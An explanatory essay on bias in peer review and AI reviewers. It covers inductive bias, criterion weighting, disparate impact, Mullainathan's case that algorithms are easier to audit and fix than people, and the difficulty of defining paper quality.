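Suppose a learner has seen two decisions. A journal accepted a paper with a proof and a new dataset, and rejected a paper with neither. The next paper has a proof but no new dataset. Exactly four rules fit the past decisions:

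| Rule | Next paper |
|---|---|
| Accept papers with a proof | Accept |
| Accept papers with a new dataset | Reject |
| Accept papers with both | Reject |
| Accept papers with either | Accept |

Two rules favour the new paper and two don't, so the examples alone can't determine how to judge it. The learner also needs a reason to prefer some rules over others, such as a preference for rules about proofs.

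That preference is not unfair to anyone in particular, and some preferences of this kind help prevent unfairness. If the accepted paper also came from a famous university and the rejected one didn't, "accept papers from famous universities" would fit the past decisions just as well. Only a prior assumption that universities are irrelevant could rule out that rule, and such an assumption is itself a bias in Mitchell's sense.

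Reviewers face the same problem when they weigh novelty against soundness. Suppose Paper J scores 9 for novelty and 5 for soundness, and Paper K scores 5 and 9. If novelty counts for 60% of the total, J wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If soundness counts for 60%, K wins by the same margin. Equal weights produce a tie, but they are also a choice, and no experiment could show that they are the right one.

A conference can still choose how much weight to give criteria such as novelty and apply the same weights to everyone. The result would reflect a view about science that some authors would reasonably object to, but it would not be reviewer bias. A reviewer would be biased if they gave novelty more weight when the author was famous, which swapping the names would reveal.

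Harder cases arise when a rule treats everyone alike but hurts one group more. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that American law distinguishes "disparate treatment", where rules treat people differently because of their group, from "disparate impact", where neutral rules mainly burden one group. The law may require a good justification for rules with a disparate impact. The paper gives the example of a security firm that hires only fast runners, which would exclude more women than men and might or might not be necessary for the job.

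Reviewers' requests for more experiments are hardest on small research groups. Such a request is justified if the paper's conclusion depends on the experiments, but not if the reviewer asks for them out of habit. Somebody has to judge whether each kind of request is justified, and a model trained to imitate past reviews can't be relied on to do so.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

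Two of the researchers who proved that fairness measures conflict are also prominent optimists about algorithms. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with black-sounding names. After months of work, the researchers had shown that employers discriminated on average, but they couldn't identify which ones did and had no reliable way to change employers' minds.

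The second study examined software that selected patients for extra medical help and affected roughly 100 million people. The software rated black patients as less at risk than equally sick white patients. Mullainathan's team found this by running patients' data through a statistical test, and traced it to the designers' decision to measure illness by the cost of a patient's past care. The health system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients. The team and the manufacturer each built a prototype that corrected the problem. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients receiving extra help.

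Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that an investigator can test what an algorithm would have decided if one detail had been different, while people cannot reliably say this about their own past decisions. In the kind of software Kleinberg and colleagues discuss, bias has to enter through the choice of what to predict, the information provided or the training procedure, and an investigator can examine all three.

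This applies very well to finding bias in AI reviewers. The identity audits worked in exactly this way and collected thousands of judgements that would have taken years to get from people.

Bias may be harder to fix in a language model than in the medical software. That software had one clear purpose, and its designers could change what it predicted. A language model learned to predict text in general, so there is no single faulty choice to replace. Editors can at least withhold the author's name, which is as simple as the fix for the medical software. For cues they can't withhold, correcting a model depends on three conditions.

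One obstacle to removing bias is limited access to commercial models. Anyone can test one by sending it papers, but outsiders can't edit it or inspect its training data to find out where a preference came from. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want companies to store their training data and let investigators inspect it. Mullainathan says this needs proper regulation, which he noted did not exist in 2019.

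The argument also assumes that the model stays the same, so that investigators can re-examine it. But AI reviewers change every few months, and Guo found that a new version can be far harsher than an older one. A conference could avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model, though it would give up later improvements.

Finally, people have to agree on what the model should get right. Mullainathan's team could compare the software's ratings with how sick the patients were, but there is no equivalent record of papers' quality. A developer who uses past acceptance decisions instead would repeat the mistake of using medical spending to measure illness. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues warn against training an algorithm to predict human judgements, because it also learns any prejudice in them.

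*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that works for both human and AI reviewers. It looks for cases where members of one group do better than similarly qualified members of another, even if no one intended this. Applying the test to peer review would mean comparing papers of similar quality, which would still require an agreed measure of quality.

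Critics raised this problem soon after Mullainathan's article appeared. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a camp that thinks AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Fortune (2019) reports on a study, led by Manish Raghavan, of 19 companies that sell hiring software. Raghavan, who co-authored the 2016 theorem, pointed out that software can recommend a more diverse set of candidates without recommending the right ones.

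Correcting for bias can also require information that a reviewer should not have. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for black students. An algorithm must know the students' race to detect that black students later earn better grades than their letters suggested, and to adjust for it. A conference that wanted to correct its human reviewers' scores for favouritism towards famous universities would likewise have to tell the software where the authors worked. It could do this after the reviews were in and still hide the authors' identities from every reviewer, human or machine.

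### What this means for a comparison with people

These arguments also apply to human reviewers, so they don't show that AI reviewers are more biased. People learn facts and stereotypes from the same experience, need prior assumptions, and have to weigh novelty against rigour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state that their theorem applies to human decisions as well as to algorithms.

Resnik rejects the reply that people are biased too. He says that a language model's bias comes from its design, which developers could change, and that society has long experience with human prejudice but little idea what to expect from a model. The first point is a good reason to demand better models, but it doesn't help an editor choose between today's models and today's reviewers. The second is less convincing for peer review. Journals have argued about blinding for decades and still know less about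 their reviewers' biases than a week of testing could reveal about a model's.

The arguments also don't establish how large the remaining bias must be. Most authors would worry about a reviewer that gave papers from famous universities an extra two points, but not about one that gave them an extra hundredth of a point, though both would be biased. An AI reviewer could therefore be less biased than people without being free of bias. Anyone who claims that an AI reviewer is less biased should say which bias they measured and how they defined fairness.
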